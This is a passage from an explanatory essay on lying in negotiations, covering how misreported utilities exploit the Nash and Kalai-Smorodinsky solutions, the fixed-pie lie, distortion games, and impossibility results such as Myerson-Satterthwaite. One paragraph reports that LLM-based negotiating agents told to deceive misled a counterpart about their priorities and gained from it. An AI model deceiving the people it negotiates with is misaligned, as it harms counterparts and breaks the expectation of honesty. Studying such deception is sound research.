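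Suppose the two business partners are choosing among plans worth (10, 0), (7, 7), (0, 10) and (10, 6). The Nash solution is (10, 6), but the second partner prefers (7, 7). If he falsely claims that the (10, 6) plan is worthless to him, the Nash solution becomes (7, 7). He gains 1 and his partner loses 3.

Other cases require more elaborate lies. The Nash solution may be a lottery over several plans, so the liar sometimes has to greatly understate the value of the plans he doesn't want to keep them out of it. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he also has to misstate the value of the plan he wants, so that it appears to give both parties the same fraction of the most each hopes to gain. He can keep his own apparent maximum high by claiming to value some outcome that the other party would never accept.

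In *Lying in negotiations* (2014), Armstrong extended the result to all bargaining solutions. Let u be Ada's true utility function and let f be the rule. Consider the set of all outcomes that the rule would select for Ada and some possible partner,

M(u) = {f(u, v) : v is a utility function that Ben could declare}.

If Ben knows u, he can get any outcome in M(u) by declaring the utility function v that leads to it. A rule meant to find a reasonable compromise in effect lets him choose the outcome he likes best from that set. Fixing the disagreement point from outside may remove some of the outcomes, but Ben can still choose among the rest. In the example above, the disagreement point was fixed at (1, 1), and Ben could still get any lottery between the swap and all ships that gave Ada more than one garden on average.

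Not every rule can be exploited. Ben has no reason to lie if his favourite outcome on the menu is always the one he would get by being honest, as when a coin toss decides which party chooses the outcome. But Armstrong observes that rules that allow more gains from trade also seem to offer more to a liar. Mutual worth has a longer menu than Nash because it allows a party to lose from a deal, which is how Ben got all the ships.

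Under the Nash solution with two parties, a liar can at most double his gain. If we measure each party's gain in multiples of what the honest Nash outcome gives it, no feasible outcome has a total above 2, a fact that Nash's own proof also uses. If Ada is honest and Ben lies, Ada still never ends up below her disagreement utility, so her gain is at least zero and Ben's is at most 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same limit, because it always gives an honest party at least half of the most it could hope for.

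Ada has no such protection. By lying, Ben can raise his gain from 2 to almost 2.5 and reduce hers from 1 to almost nothing. Like the victim Armstrong describes, she still believes that she got a good deal.

### Lies that keep a deal looking fair

Human negotiators rarely submit utility functions to a formula, but many want a deal to be fair and efficient. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) shows how a liar can exploit this. The liar looks for the false preferences that will gain him the most while the other party still sees the final deal as fair and efficient. The paper counts a deal as fair if both parties gain equally.

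In the paper's main example, a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5. The woman values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, she takes two apples and he takes the rest, so each gets fruit they value at $20. If she instead claims to value all six pieces equally, as he does, trading apples for oranges seems to benefit no one, and any even split looks fair. She offers to take the three apples and leave him the three oranges. He gets $15 worth of fruit, half of what the whole basket is worth to him, and thinks she also gets $15 worth, but the apples are worth $30 to her.

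In what Gratch and colleagues call the "fixed-pie lie", the liar pretends to have the same preferences as the other party, so that whatever one side gains, the other appears to lose. The lie is easy to believe because people tend to enter negotiations expecting the other side's interests to be opposed to their own. It hides the existence of a better deal, and the liar keeps all the extra value.

In a negotiation over five issues, where each party ranks the issues and gives them weights from 1 to 5, there are 120 possible rankings for each party and 14,400 combinations. If the parties can divide each issue as finely as they like, falsely claiming to share the other party's ranking benefits the liar in every combination except those where the rankings really are the same, which makes the claim true. The honest party always gets 7.5, half of the apparent total of 15. If the rankings are exact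 opposites, both parties would get 10.5 by being honest, but the lie gives the liar 12.75 and the honest party 7.5.

These results assume that a liar can misstate the order of his priorities but not how strongly he feels about them. Under this restriction, and when the issues are equally divisible, the fixed-pie lie is the best one available. Whether the lie works also depends on who makes the proposal. Once the woman has claimed to value apples and oranges equally, giving her three apples looks as fair as giving her three oranges, and she does well only because she can steer the choice towards the apples. Ben doesn't need to steer the choice, because the Nash solution selects a single lottery based on his declarations.

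The same researchers tested whether people fall for the lie. They showed 75 online participants a conversation about dividing a basket of fruit, which ended in the same offer for everyone. When the other party had told the fixed-pie lie, 88 percent said they would accept. When it had honestly revealed different preferences, only 58 percent would, because they could see that it was keeping most of the benefit for itself. Participants who saw the lie also rated the offer as fairer, at 3.7 against 2.8 on a five-point scale. The groups were small and the negotiation was imaginary, so I would not read much into the exact percentages. But participants clearly judged the offer by how much it seemed to benefit the other party, which a liar can control by misstating its preferences.

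### What the liar needs to know

Ben's lie depends on his knowing what Ada wants. Suppose he thinks all ships is worth 0 to her, but it is worth −3 because she would be ruined if nobody built a garden. If Ben is honest, the Nash solution is still the swap, and he gets 3. If he declares the false values in the table, Ada will accept a lottery only if it has a very high chance of the swap, to make up for the risk of all ships. But Ben has claimed to dislike the swap, so by his declared values no such lottery is better for him than acting alone. They make no deal, and he gets 1.

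*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) distinguishes a profitable lie, which helps the liar for at least one set of declarations by the others, from a safe lie, which never hurts him whatever they declare. Ben's lie is profitable but not safe, so he would not tell it if he were cautious and knew nothing about Ada. Other rules allow lies that are both profitable and safe. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays what he bid, an honest bidder gains nothing even if he wins, because he pays exactly what the item is worth to him. Bidding slightly less therefore cannot hurt him and may help, even if he knows nothing about the other bidders.

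A liar can also try to learn what the other party wants, but people usually expect something in return for information. Gratch and colleagues simulated a negotiator who asks an honest partner which of two issues matters more, and must say something about its own priorities after each answer. Ten questions reveal a full ranking of five issues. The fixed-pie lie did best once the partner's ranking was fully known. With fewer questions, at least one of the two lying strategies they tried often beat honesty, but at some points honesty beat both. An early lie can commit the liar to wanting something that he later discovers he could have traded away.

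Knowing what the other party wants doesn't guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiating agents based on large language models what their partners wanted. The agents represented this accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. An agent told to deceive can do better in at least some cases. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), two countries negotiate over a river. One cares most about irrigation but leads the other to think it cares most about hydropower, the other's own priority, and ends up with the higher utility.

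### Which lies the rule allows

Armstrong lets the liar declare any utility function, which matters a great deal when there are more than two parties. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) studied voters who share a budget among projects. They measured a rule's "incentive ratio", the most by which a lie can multiply a voter's utility. For the rule that maximises the product of utilities, the ratio is 2 for any number of voters, as long as the utility functions they declare are concave (roughly, without increasing returns) and never negative. The proof uses the fact that adding one voter, whatever she declares, can't shrink the product of the others' utilities by more than a factor of about 2.72, so she can't lower their utilities enough to more than double her own.

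The ban on values below zero is essential. Suppose ten people each want the money to go to a different project. If they are honest, each project gets a tenth. If one of them could claim that any share below 99 percent was worse for her than no deal, the Nash solution would give her project 99.1 percent. Ben uses the same trick when he says that the swap is worse than acting alone. A simple ban would not work in his case, because the all-gardens outcome really is worse for him than acting alone, and he has to be able to say so when he is being honest.

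The egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible, is much easier to exploit. Its incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of projects. Aziz and colleagues give an example with seven voters and three projects, a, b and c. Two voters like only a, three like a and b, one likes b and c, and one likes only c. The rule splits the money equally between a and c, so half of it goes to projects liked by the voter who likes b and c. If she pretends to like only b, each project gets a third, so two-thirds of the money goes to projects she likes.

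In simulated elections, they found profitable lies under both rules in almost every case, but the profits were never large under the Nash rule. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, proved the same limit of 2 for dividing a cake when people value different parts of it differently. They suggest that a limited profit may not be worth the trouble, since a liar has to learn about the others and then calculate the best lie. That is plausible for a person dividing land with her neighbours, but less so for a party that negotiates often enough to automate the calculation. A limit on the liar's profit also doesn't show how much Ada can lose.

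### Whether anyone believes the lie

Ben's lie works only if Ada has to take his word for what he wants. If she knew his preferences as well as he knows hers, as Nash assumed, she would tell him that he has never minded gardens.

The man with the oranges may be able to test the woman's claim. Gratch and colleagues suggest offering the liar the reverse of the deal she proposed. He could say, "How about I take all the apples and you take all the oranges?" If she valued all fruit equally, she would not mind. Since she doesn't, she must either accept oranges she has no use for or admit that she has changed her story.

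Ada could test Ben's claim in a similar way, by offering to leave her site idle if he leaves his idle. If a garden really cancelled out 4.5 ships for him, he would gladly give up one ship to prevent a garden. If he doesn't actually mind gardens, he would lose his only ship and get nothing for it. But Ada will lose her garden if Ben accepts, which he will do if he is telling the truth or is willing to lose a ship to protect his story.

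A liar who negotiates repeatedly also has to keep his lies consistent. A company that tells different lies to different customers may be found out when the customers talk to each other. Social norms offer less protection than one might expect. Gratch and colleagues note that the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts. Ben could get into trouble for lying about how many ships his site can build, but probably not for lying about how much he hates gardens.

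## What happens when both sides misreport?

So far only Ben has lied. If Ada lies too, the best declaration for each may depend on what the other declares. Economists study this with the distortion game. Each party declares a utility function, a bargaining solution f picks an outcome based on the two declarations, and each party judges that outcome by its true utility function. If Ada's true utility function is u and Ben's is v, and they declare u′ and v′, Ada ends up with utility u(f(u′, v′)) and Ben with v(f(u′, v′)).

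A pair of declarations is a Nash equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing its own declaration while the other's stays the same. (This idea of Nash's is unrelated to maximising a product.) Which equilibria exist depends mostly on what the parties can lie about.

### Lying about attitudes to risk

Suppose a sister and a brother are dividing an inheritance and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each knows that the other wants as much as possible, so neither can lie about that, but neither can see how much risk the other would take. The brother is risk-neutral, so he is equally happy with half for certain or a coin toss for the whole. The sister is more cautious, and would accept as little as a quarter for certain instead of the coin toss. If her share is s, her utility is √s and his is 1 − s. The Nash solution maximises √s × (1 − s), which gives her a third and him two-thirds.

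The sister's caution reduces her share because she is less willing than her brother to risk a breakdown in talks. Suppose they are about to agree on an even split, and each considers holding out for an extra 1 percent of the inheritance. The brother would hold out if the chance of a breakdown were below about 2 percent, but the sister would do so only if it were below about 1 percent. At the Nash solution, these limits are equal, at about 1.5 percent.

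Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party gets less when its opponent is less risk-averse. The sister therefore has a reason to hide her caution. The table shows her share under the Nash solution. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, she gets about 38 percent.

| | Brother declares he is risk-neutral | Brother declares he is as cautious as she is |
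|---|---|---|
| Sister declares she is risk-neutral | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Sister declares she is cautious | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whatever the other declares, she does better in the top row and her brother does better in the left column. If neither can claim to enjoy risk, both declare themselves risk-neutral and split the inheritance equally. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) established this for a single good. Yakar Kannai had shown in 1977 that something similar holds for several goods, as long as everyone knows which bundles each party prefers. Each party then declares the least risk-averse utility function that fits those preferences.

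Only the sister has changed her report, and she gains a sixth of the inheritance. Her brother has no room to exaggerate because he is already risk-neutral. One could see this as a bias in favour of the party with more room to misreport, or as a welcome correction to a rule that penalises people for being cautious.

Caution does not always weaken a bargainer. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, found that its effect depends on how a party feels about the risk of ending up with nothing, or nearly nothing. They proved that for any bargainer there could be another who is more cautious about every gamble among reasonably good deals, yet gets more out of every opponent. The sister therefore mainly has to hide her fear of having no deal at all.

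Roth and Rothblum (1982) pointed out in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that caution can even help a party if a deal might leave it worse off than no deal. Suppose that Ada and Ben can cooperate only on a venture with one winner, who gains 2, and one loser, who loses 1. Both are risk-neutral, so the Nash solution gives each an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If Ada claims that losing would be worth −1.5 to her, she appears more cautious, and the rule raises her chance of winning to about 55 percent to make up for the risk. Her true expected gain rises to about 0.64.

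### Pretending to enjoy risk

*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) studies a distortion game in which the parties can claim to be risk-neutral or even to enjoy risk. Gómez asks why someone willing to lie about her attitude to risk would stop at claiming to be risk-neutral. An arbitrator might reject a claim to enjoy risk, but many negotiations have no arbitrator.

The inheritance is a simplified version of Gómez's main example, in which the parties divide two goods but want them in the same proportions. When a party claims to enjoy risk, the declared utilities of the possible divisions may no longer form a convex set. Gómez assumes that the parties then toss a coin for everything, which gives each sibling a true utility of 1/2.

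The Nash solution always gives each sibling at least half of the utility they claim to get from the whole inheritance. The brother can exploit this by claiming to love risk so much that three-quarters of the inheritance is worth only half as much to him as all of it. Any agreement must then give him at least three-quarters. His sister can get the remaining quarter by declaring a utility function that mirrors his, or she can make a declaration that clashes with his and leads to the coin toss. The quarter gives her a utility of √(1/4) = 1/2, the same as the coin toss, so she has no reason to refuse it.

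She and her brother can each fall back on the coin toss, so she will not accept less than a quarter and he will not accept less than half. Gómez shows that every division between these limits is an equilibrium outcome.

| What the siblings can declare | Sister's share | Brother's share |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Any degree of caution, or none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any attitude to risk | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 |

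It now matters who goes first. The brother can get three-quarters if he commits to his declaration before his sister makes hers, and she can get half if she commits first. Under the stricter rules, the order made no difference, because each sibling's best declaration did not depend on the other's.

If she holds out for half while he holds out for three-quarters, they toss the coin. This is also an equilibrium, but both would do better if she took three-eighths and he took five-eighths. Their utilities would then be about 0.61 and 0.63, instead of 0.5 each.

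The sister's minimum of a quarter comes from the coin toss. If clashing declarations instead left both siblings with nothing, which seems a more natural way to model failed talks, the same reasoning would allow any division.

### Lying about which goods one wants

With several goods, the parties may also be able to lie about which goods they prefer. Each party's best declaration then depends on what the other declares. But some equilibria lead to the same outcome as a competitive market.

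Suppose a baker and a cook each own 6 sacks of flour and 6 sacks of rice. The baker's utility from f sacks of flour and r sacks of rice is f^(2/3) × r^(1/3), and the cook's is f^(1/3) × r^(2/3). If flour and rice traded at the same price, each person could afford any combination of 12 sacks. The baker would choose 8 of flour and 4 of rice, and the cook would choose 4 of flour and 8 of rice. These choices add up to exactly the 12 sacks of flour and 12 sacks of rice that they own between them. Economists call this a competitive, or Walrasian, allocation, meaning that everyone gets the best bundle they can afford at the going prices and supply equals demand.

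Now suppose the two parties use a bargaining solution instead of a market, and each keeps their own sacks if they make no deal. Both falsely declare the linear utility function f + r, meaning that a sack of flour is worth as much to them as a sack of rice. According to these declarations, every division that leaves each of them with 12 sacks is equally good, so the rule needs a way to break the tie. In the formal game, the parties also propose divisions, and both can propose the one that the market would have produced.

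The baker can't do better by declaring something else. Judging by what the cook declared, the rule never leaves her worse off than with no deal, so she must end up with at least 12 sacks in total. That leaves the baker with at most 12, whatever he declares. The bundles of up to 12 sacks are exactly those he could have got by trading in the market, and the best of them for him is 8 sacks of flour and 4 of rice. The same argument applies to the cook. In effect, each party's declaration sets the exchange rate at which the other can trade, and the other picks the best bundle available at that rate.

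Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that when two parties divide a common stock of goods, the allocations of a competitive market where both have equal incomes are equilibrium outcomes under a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the result to any number of parties who start with goods of their own. In both versions, nobody can plan to buy more of a good than exists. Kıbrıs's proof assumes only that the rule is efficient and never leaves anyone worse off than with no deal. Even a rule that gave the cook the entire declared gain would allow the same outcome.

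Kıbrıs also proves the converse. If the parties declare linear utility functions and none of them can gain by changing their report, the outcome is a competitive allocation. With more than two parties, he also has to assume that they all prefer having some of every good to going without one. The declared exchange rates must then match, because otherwise the rule would have the parties trade until someone ran out of a good. That person would have done better by reporting honestly, which would have gotten them a deal at least as good as what they brought.

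The same pattern appears under other rules. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) considers a rule that rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises the sum. Competitive allocations are again equilibrium outcomes, and under some conditions they are the only ones. *Let them cheat!* (Velez and Thomson, 2009) studies a rule that measures a person's sacrifice by how many feasible bundles they would prefer to their own, and makes these sacrifices equal and as small as possible. If people want more of every good as they get richer, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the competitive allocations that start from an equal division. Otherwise, some equilibria may be wasteful.

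In these market-like equilibria, the differences between the rules disappear, so an arbitrator may get the same division from the Nash rule as from Kalai-Smorodinsky. Each party's share depends on what it starts with and which goods it prefers, not on its attitude to risk.

But the parties might not reach such an equilibrium. The baker and the cook would have to declare the exchange rate that a market would have set, and they may not know each other's preferences well enough to work it out. They could also get stuck in a different equilibrium. Suppose each declares the utility function

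min(f, r) + 0.1(f + r),

where min(f, r) is the smaller of the two amounts. Each is claiming to need flour and rice in equal quantities. Starting from 6 sacks of each, such a person would give up a sack of one only in return for 11 sacks of the other. Neither the baker nor the cook is willing to pay that price, so they don't trade, and neither can change this alone. Both lose the roughly 6 percent gain in utility they would have got from the market allocation.

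An arbitrator could prevent this by asking only how many points each sack is worth, which forces the parties to declare linear utility functions. Kıbrıs suggests such a restriction, or publicizing that linear declarations lead to a desirable outcome.

Even when both declarations are linear, misreporting can prevent a worthwhile deal over something the parties will share. Suppose two towns are considering a park that costs $1 million per hectare. Each hectare is worth $0.7 million to each town, but each declares that it is worth only $0.2 million. According to the declarations, the park is not worth building. Neither town would gain by declaring a higher value on its own, because the rule will not charge the other town more than the $0.2 million per hectare it declared. The town that raised its declaration would have to pay at least $0.8 million for a hectare worth $0.7 million to it. The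 park is therefore not built, although each hectare would bring $1.4 million in benefits.

Kıbrıs shows that linear declarations can fail in this way for shared goods. They lead to a good outcome if every party prefers keeping some money and having some of the shared good to going without one or the other. The result then resembles a market in which each town pays its own price per hectare, the prices add up to the cost, and both towns want a park of the same size.

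### Lying about anything

Armstrong is more pessimistic. He says that if both parties lie by claiming that every plan except their favourite is worse than no deal, the standard outcome is the disagreement point. The exception is when one plan is better for both than all the others, because then they lie in favour of the same plan.

For example, suppose Ben tells the same lie as before, claiming that the swap is worse for him than acting alone. Ada lies similarly, claiming that acting alone is worth 1 to her, the swap 0, all gardens 3 and all ships −3. The table shows their true utilities under the Nash solution.

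| | Ben is honest | Ben lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ada is honest | (2, 3) | (1.25, 3.38) |
| Ada lies | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |

If only Ada lies, the rule chooses a coin toss between the swap and all gardens, so she gains half a garden and Ben loses a ship and a half. If both lie, no plan or lottery appears to benefit both of them, so they act alone. Ada then gets one garden fewer, and Ben two ships fewer, than if both had been honest.

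With only these declarations to choose from, however, mutual lying is not an equilibrium. If Ben is sure that Ada will lie, he gets 1.5 by being honest and only 1 by lying. Ada should likewise be honest if she is sure that Ben will lie. In each of the two equilibria, one party lies and the other gives in. This is a game of chicken, and the deal collapses if both commit to lying at the same time or each expects the other to back down. As with the siblings, whoever can commit first has the advantage.

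If both sides can declare anything, giving in may bring almost no benefit, because a more extreme liar leaves the other party with barely more than it would get from no deal. There is also an equilibrium in which both claim that every deal is worse than acting alone, because neither Ada nor Ben can bring about a deal the other has ruled out by declaring something else.

But lying can also lead them to the swap. Suppose each claims that the swap is the only plan better than acting alone, and puts the other plans far below it. The rule then picks the swap, and neither can gain more than a tiny amount by changing their report. Armstrong left open whether several rounds of lying and counter-lying would ever settle. In this example, they could settle in many places, so the collapse he describes is a serious danger but not the only possible result.

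### Which assumptions fit which negotiations

In the economists' model, the parties must declare utility functions that are increasing and concave in the goods they receive. Increasing means that more is better, so the sister can't claim that a third of the inheritance is worse than nothing. If both siblings get nothing without a deal, they must declare any division that gives each of them something better than no deal, so lying can't prevent an agreement. Concave means that they can't claim to enjoy risk, which rules out the brother's demand for three-quarters. Armstrong's agents face neither restriction, so they can assign any value to any plan, including a value below that of no deal.

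The economists' assumptions suit heirs who ask an arbitrator to divide an estate. Nobody would believe an heir who claimed to prefer less money, and the arbitrator can ask each heir to assign points to each item. Gómez's version is more realistic if the heirs negotiate by themselves, because one of them may convincingly claim that he would rather gamble on a court case than accept less than three-quarters.

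Requiring the declarations to be increasing gives less protection when the parties already own something, because a trade also takes something from each of them. Two companies exchanging licences could both overstate the value of what they are giving up, as the baker and the cook did, until no exchange seems worthwhile. Like the two towns, two governments sharing the cost of a bridge would both like to have it, but each has a reason to say that it hardly needs one.

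Armstrong's assumption fits best when the parties disagree about what is good. In coalition talks, a party can plausibly say that it would rather stay in opposition than accept a particular law, even if the law would do it no harm. Paul, who thinks animals do not matter morally, could tell Victoria that giving up meat would make him miserable unless she gave 5 percent of her income to the global poor instead of 1. She could reply that she would not give more than half a percent. Neither claim is absurd, and if neither of them compromises, Paul goes on eating meat and Victoria gives the poor nothing.

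## Can any rule make honesty the best policy?

Ada and Ben would avoid these losses with an efficient rule that gave nobody a reason to lie. Armstrong proved that liars can exploit any efficient and symmetric rule that depends only on utilities. Economists have searched a wider range of rules, including ones that use money and ones that favour one party. Whether a rule can make honesty the best policy depends on what the parties might want, what the rule must guarantee them, and what the person running it knows in advance.

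### Two traders without money

Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when two people exchange two goods, no strategy-proof rule is both efficient and voluntary. A rule is voluntary if it never leaves either person worse off than if they had kept what they brought. The result holds even for rules that favor one person, but it assumes that the rule must work for all ordinary preferences, meaning those of people who want more of each good and do not prefer extremes to mixtures.

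The baker and the cook show why. In the market allocation, the baker trades 2 of his 6 sacks of rice for 2 of the cook's 6 sacks of flour, and each has a utility of about 6.35. This allocation is efficient, so no rule can give both of them more, and under any rule at least one of them gets 6.35 or less by being honest.

Suppose the baker gets a utility of 6.35 or less. He can claim that a sack of flour is worth only 0.8 sacks of rice to him. If the cook is honest, every efficient allocation that seems to leave neither of them worse off now gives him at least 7.5 sacks of flour and 4.8 sacks of rice. His true utility from that bundle is about 6.46, so he gains by lying. By pretending not to care much about flour, he gets it at a better rate, giving up at most 1.2 sacks of rice for 1.5 of flour instead of 2 for 2. If the cook gets 6.35 or less, she can tell the same lie about rice.

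### A buyer and a seller

Money ought to help, because a rule can then pay people to be honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, examined the simplest case, in which a seller owns one object that a buyer might want. The object is worth s to her and b to him, and efficiency requires that they trade whenever b is greater than s. They made four main assumptions:

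- Each trader knows their own value but not the other's. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap, so the traders cannot be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
- Both traders are risk-neutral, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.
- Nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

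They also replaced strategy-proofness with a weaker requirement, that honesty be the best policy on average for a trader who expects the other to be honest. They proved that even then, no rule is efficient.

The result applies to haggling as well as to formal rules. Suppose the traders are in equilibrium in some bargaining game. A mediator could instead ask each trader for their value in confidence, then make the moves a trader with that value would have made. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so the traders would not have been in equilibrium. This argument, called the revelation principle, implies that if no honest rule is efficient, no bargaining game has an efficient equilibrium.

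The proof works by adding up what each side must receive to be honest. Suppose that both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Let q(b) be the chance that a buyer who declares b gets the object, and let U(b) be the expected gain of an honest buyer whose value is b. If this buyer declares a lower value c, he has the same chance of getting the object and expects to pay the same as a buyer whose value really is c, but the object is worth b − c more to him. He will be honest only if

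U(b) ≥ U(c) + (b − c)·q(c).

The same argument applies to a buyer who exaggerates. Comparing values that are very close together shows that the buyer's expected gain must rise with his value at the rate q(b). A buyer with a value of 0 must not expect a loss, so a buyer with value b must expect to gain at least the area under q between 0 and b.

Under an efficient rule, q(b) equals b, because b is the chance that the seller's value is lower. The buyer must therefore expect at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with value s must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6, so together they need 1/3.

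But trade does not create that much. A buyer with value b meets a seller with a lower value with probability b, and the average difference between their values is then b/2. The expected gain from trade is therefore b²/2, which averages 1/6 across buyers. The rule requires twice that amount, so an outside subsidy averaging 1/6 per meeting would have to cover the difference.

With other ranges, even the least promising buyer and seller may expect to gain something, so the rule could charge everyone a fee for taking part. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a version of the proof which shows that such fees never cover the whole shortfall if the traders are unsure whether a trade is worthwhile.

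The problem is easy if the buyer and seller are sure that a trade is worthwhile. For example, if both know that the seller's value is below 0.4 and the buyer's is above 0.6, they can trade at 0.5. Gaps between the possible values can also help. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. Offering a price of 2, which either may refuse, produces a trade exactly when one is worthwhile. But if there is even a small chance of each value in between, no rule is efficient.

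The result also depends on when the traders can withdraw. If they sign up before learning their values, each could pay an entry fee of 1/12, and the two fees would cover the average shortfall of 1/6. Each would still expect to gain 1/12. But a buyer who already knew that his value was below about 0.41 would expect to lose and refuse to sign.

Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that an extra dollar is always worth the same. They assumed instead that the object is a normal good, roughly one that people will pay more for when they are richer. Efficient trade is then possible if the traders' utility functions do not depend too strongly on their private information. So a negotiator can't conclude that some good deals must fail just because the other side has private information.

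### How much of the gain survives

The same reasoning shows how close an honest rule can come to efficiency. If a buyer with value t has a chance of trading, every buyer with a higher value must expect a larger gain, and those buyers make up a fraction 1 − t of the total. On average, then, a trade between a buyer with value b and a seller with value s requires leaving 1 − b with buyers and, by the same argument, s with sellers. The trade itself creates b − s. Averaged over all the trades that a rule allows, we need

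b − s ≥ (1 − b) + s,

so the average difference between the traders' values must be at least 1/2.

If they trade whenever b is greater than s, the average difference is only 1/3. Skipping the trades that create the least value raises this average with the smallest loss of total gain. For any positive difference d, the probability density of b − s is 1 − d, so differences above a cut-off c average (1 + 2c)/3, which reaches 1/2 when c is 1/4. The expected gain is then the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84 percent of the maximum of 1/6.

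Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a game that achieves this, now known as the double auction. The buyer and the seller each secretly write down a price. They trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, and the price they trade at is the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they trade. A buyer with a value of 0.5 offers only about 0.42, so they miss a trade that would have created a gain of 0.2.

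Neither trader is honest in this game, but a mediator could do the exaggerating for them. The traders would tell the mediator their true values and, if the buyer's value b exceeded the seller's value s by at least 1/4, trade at a price of (s + b + 1/2)/3. Neither would then have a reason to lie if they expected the other to be honest.

A simpler rule fixes the price at 1/2, and the two agents trade only if both accept it. Both accept when the seller's value s is below 1/2 and the buyer's value b is above it, which happens with probability 1/4. In those cases the seller's value averages 1/4 and the buyer's averages 3/4, so the average gain from a trade is 1/2 and the expected gain is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

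| Rule | When they trade | Expected gain | Share of full gain | Honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency | b is greater than s | 1/6 | 100% | Not without a subsidy |
| Double auction, through a mediator | b exceeds s by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | If the other is honest |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s is below 1/2 and b above it | 1/8 | 75% | Always |

The double auction's advantage over the fixed price is less secure than it looks in the table. Chatterjee and Samuelson found infinitely many equilibria, and the traders get 84 percent only if both play the right one. They must also be willing to walk away from trades that would benefit both. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, with probability 7/32, the two offers reveal that a trade would produce a gain, but one of less than 1/4. Both traders would then like to reopen the talks. But if they expect to do so, they have less to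 lose by exaggerating at the start, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

Negotiators who divide several goods face the same difficulty, even if they don't haggle over who gets the larger share. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) describes two people who divide food and sports equipment. One of them either cares intensely about both, especially the equipment, or cares only mildly and prefers the food. The best plan would give him nearly everything in the first case and very little in the second, so he would always claim to care intensely. To deter this, the plan can give him too little food and too much equipment when he makes that claim, which puts him off more if he is lying, because he would then prefer food. But if he is telling the truth, both people would afterward like to trade some of his equipment for food. They have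 to commit not to, because otherwise he would again gain by lying.

### Random dictators and fixed offers

In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong suggested that variants of random dictatorship seem to be the only strategy-proof bargaining solutions. In random dictatorship, a lottery with fixed odds selects one party, who then chooses any outcome. A party's declaration matters only if that party wins the lottery, so neither party ever has a reason to lie. If Ada and Ben each have an even chance of winning, they get all gardens or all ships, which is worth (1.5, 2) on average. This is better than acting alone, but Ada averages half a garden less than under the swap, and Ben averages one ship less.

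Two theorems support the conjecture. In 1977 Allan Gibbard studied rules that use people's rankings of the outcomes and may pick a lottery. He proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules that either depend on only one person's ranking or can choose only between two outcomes fixed in advance. If there are at least three outcomes, and the rule must choose an outcome whenever it is everyone's favourite, then only random dictatorship is strategy-proof. In 1980 Aanund Hylland proved that this last result still holds if people declare full utility functions, as they do under a bargaining solution.

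The theorems assume that people may have any preferences, and that the rule can reach every outcome they might agree on. If we drop the second assumption, there are other strategy-proof rules. For example, Ada and Ben could agree to swap sites if both say yes and to act alone otherwise. Neither can gain by lying about whether they prefer the swap, and the result is (2, 3), which is efficient. Each has a veto, so this isn't random dictatorship. Hylland's theorem doesn't apply because Ada and Ben would not build all ships under this rule even if both wanted to.

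Armstrong's conjecture is therefore false for rules in general, though it is nearly true for the bargaining solutions he had in mind. These use only the utilities of the possible plans, so they can't single out the swap by name, and they are meant to find a good outcome for any two parties, whatever they want.

Someone has to choose the fixed offer without relying on what the parties declare. If Ada chooses it, she will propose the lottery that gives her almost 8/3 gardens and leaves Ben with barely more than the one ship he could build alone. A commenter on *Lying in negotiations* pointed out that shops do this all the time when they set a price that customers can take or leave. If the seller in the earlier example names the price, she asks for (1 + s)/2. The expected total gain is again 1/8, but she gets two-thirds of it.

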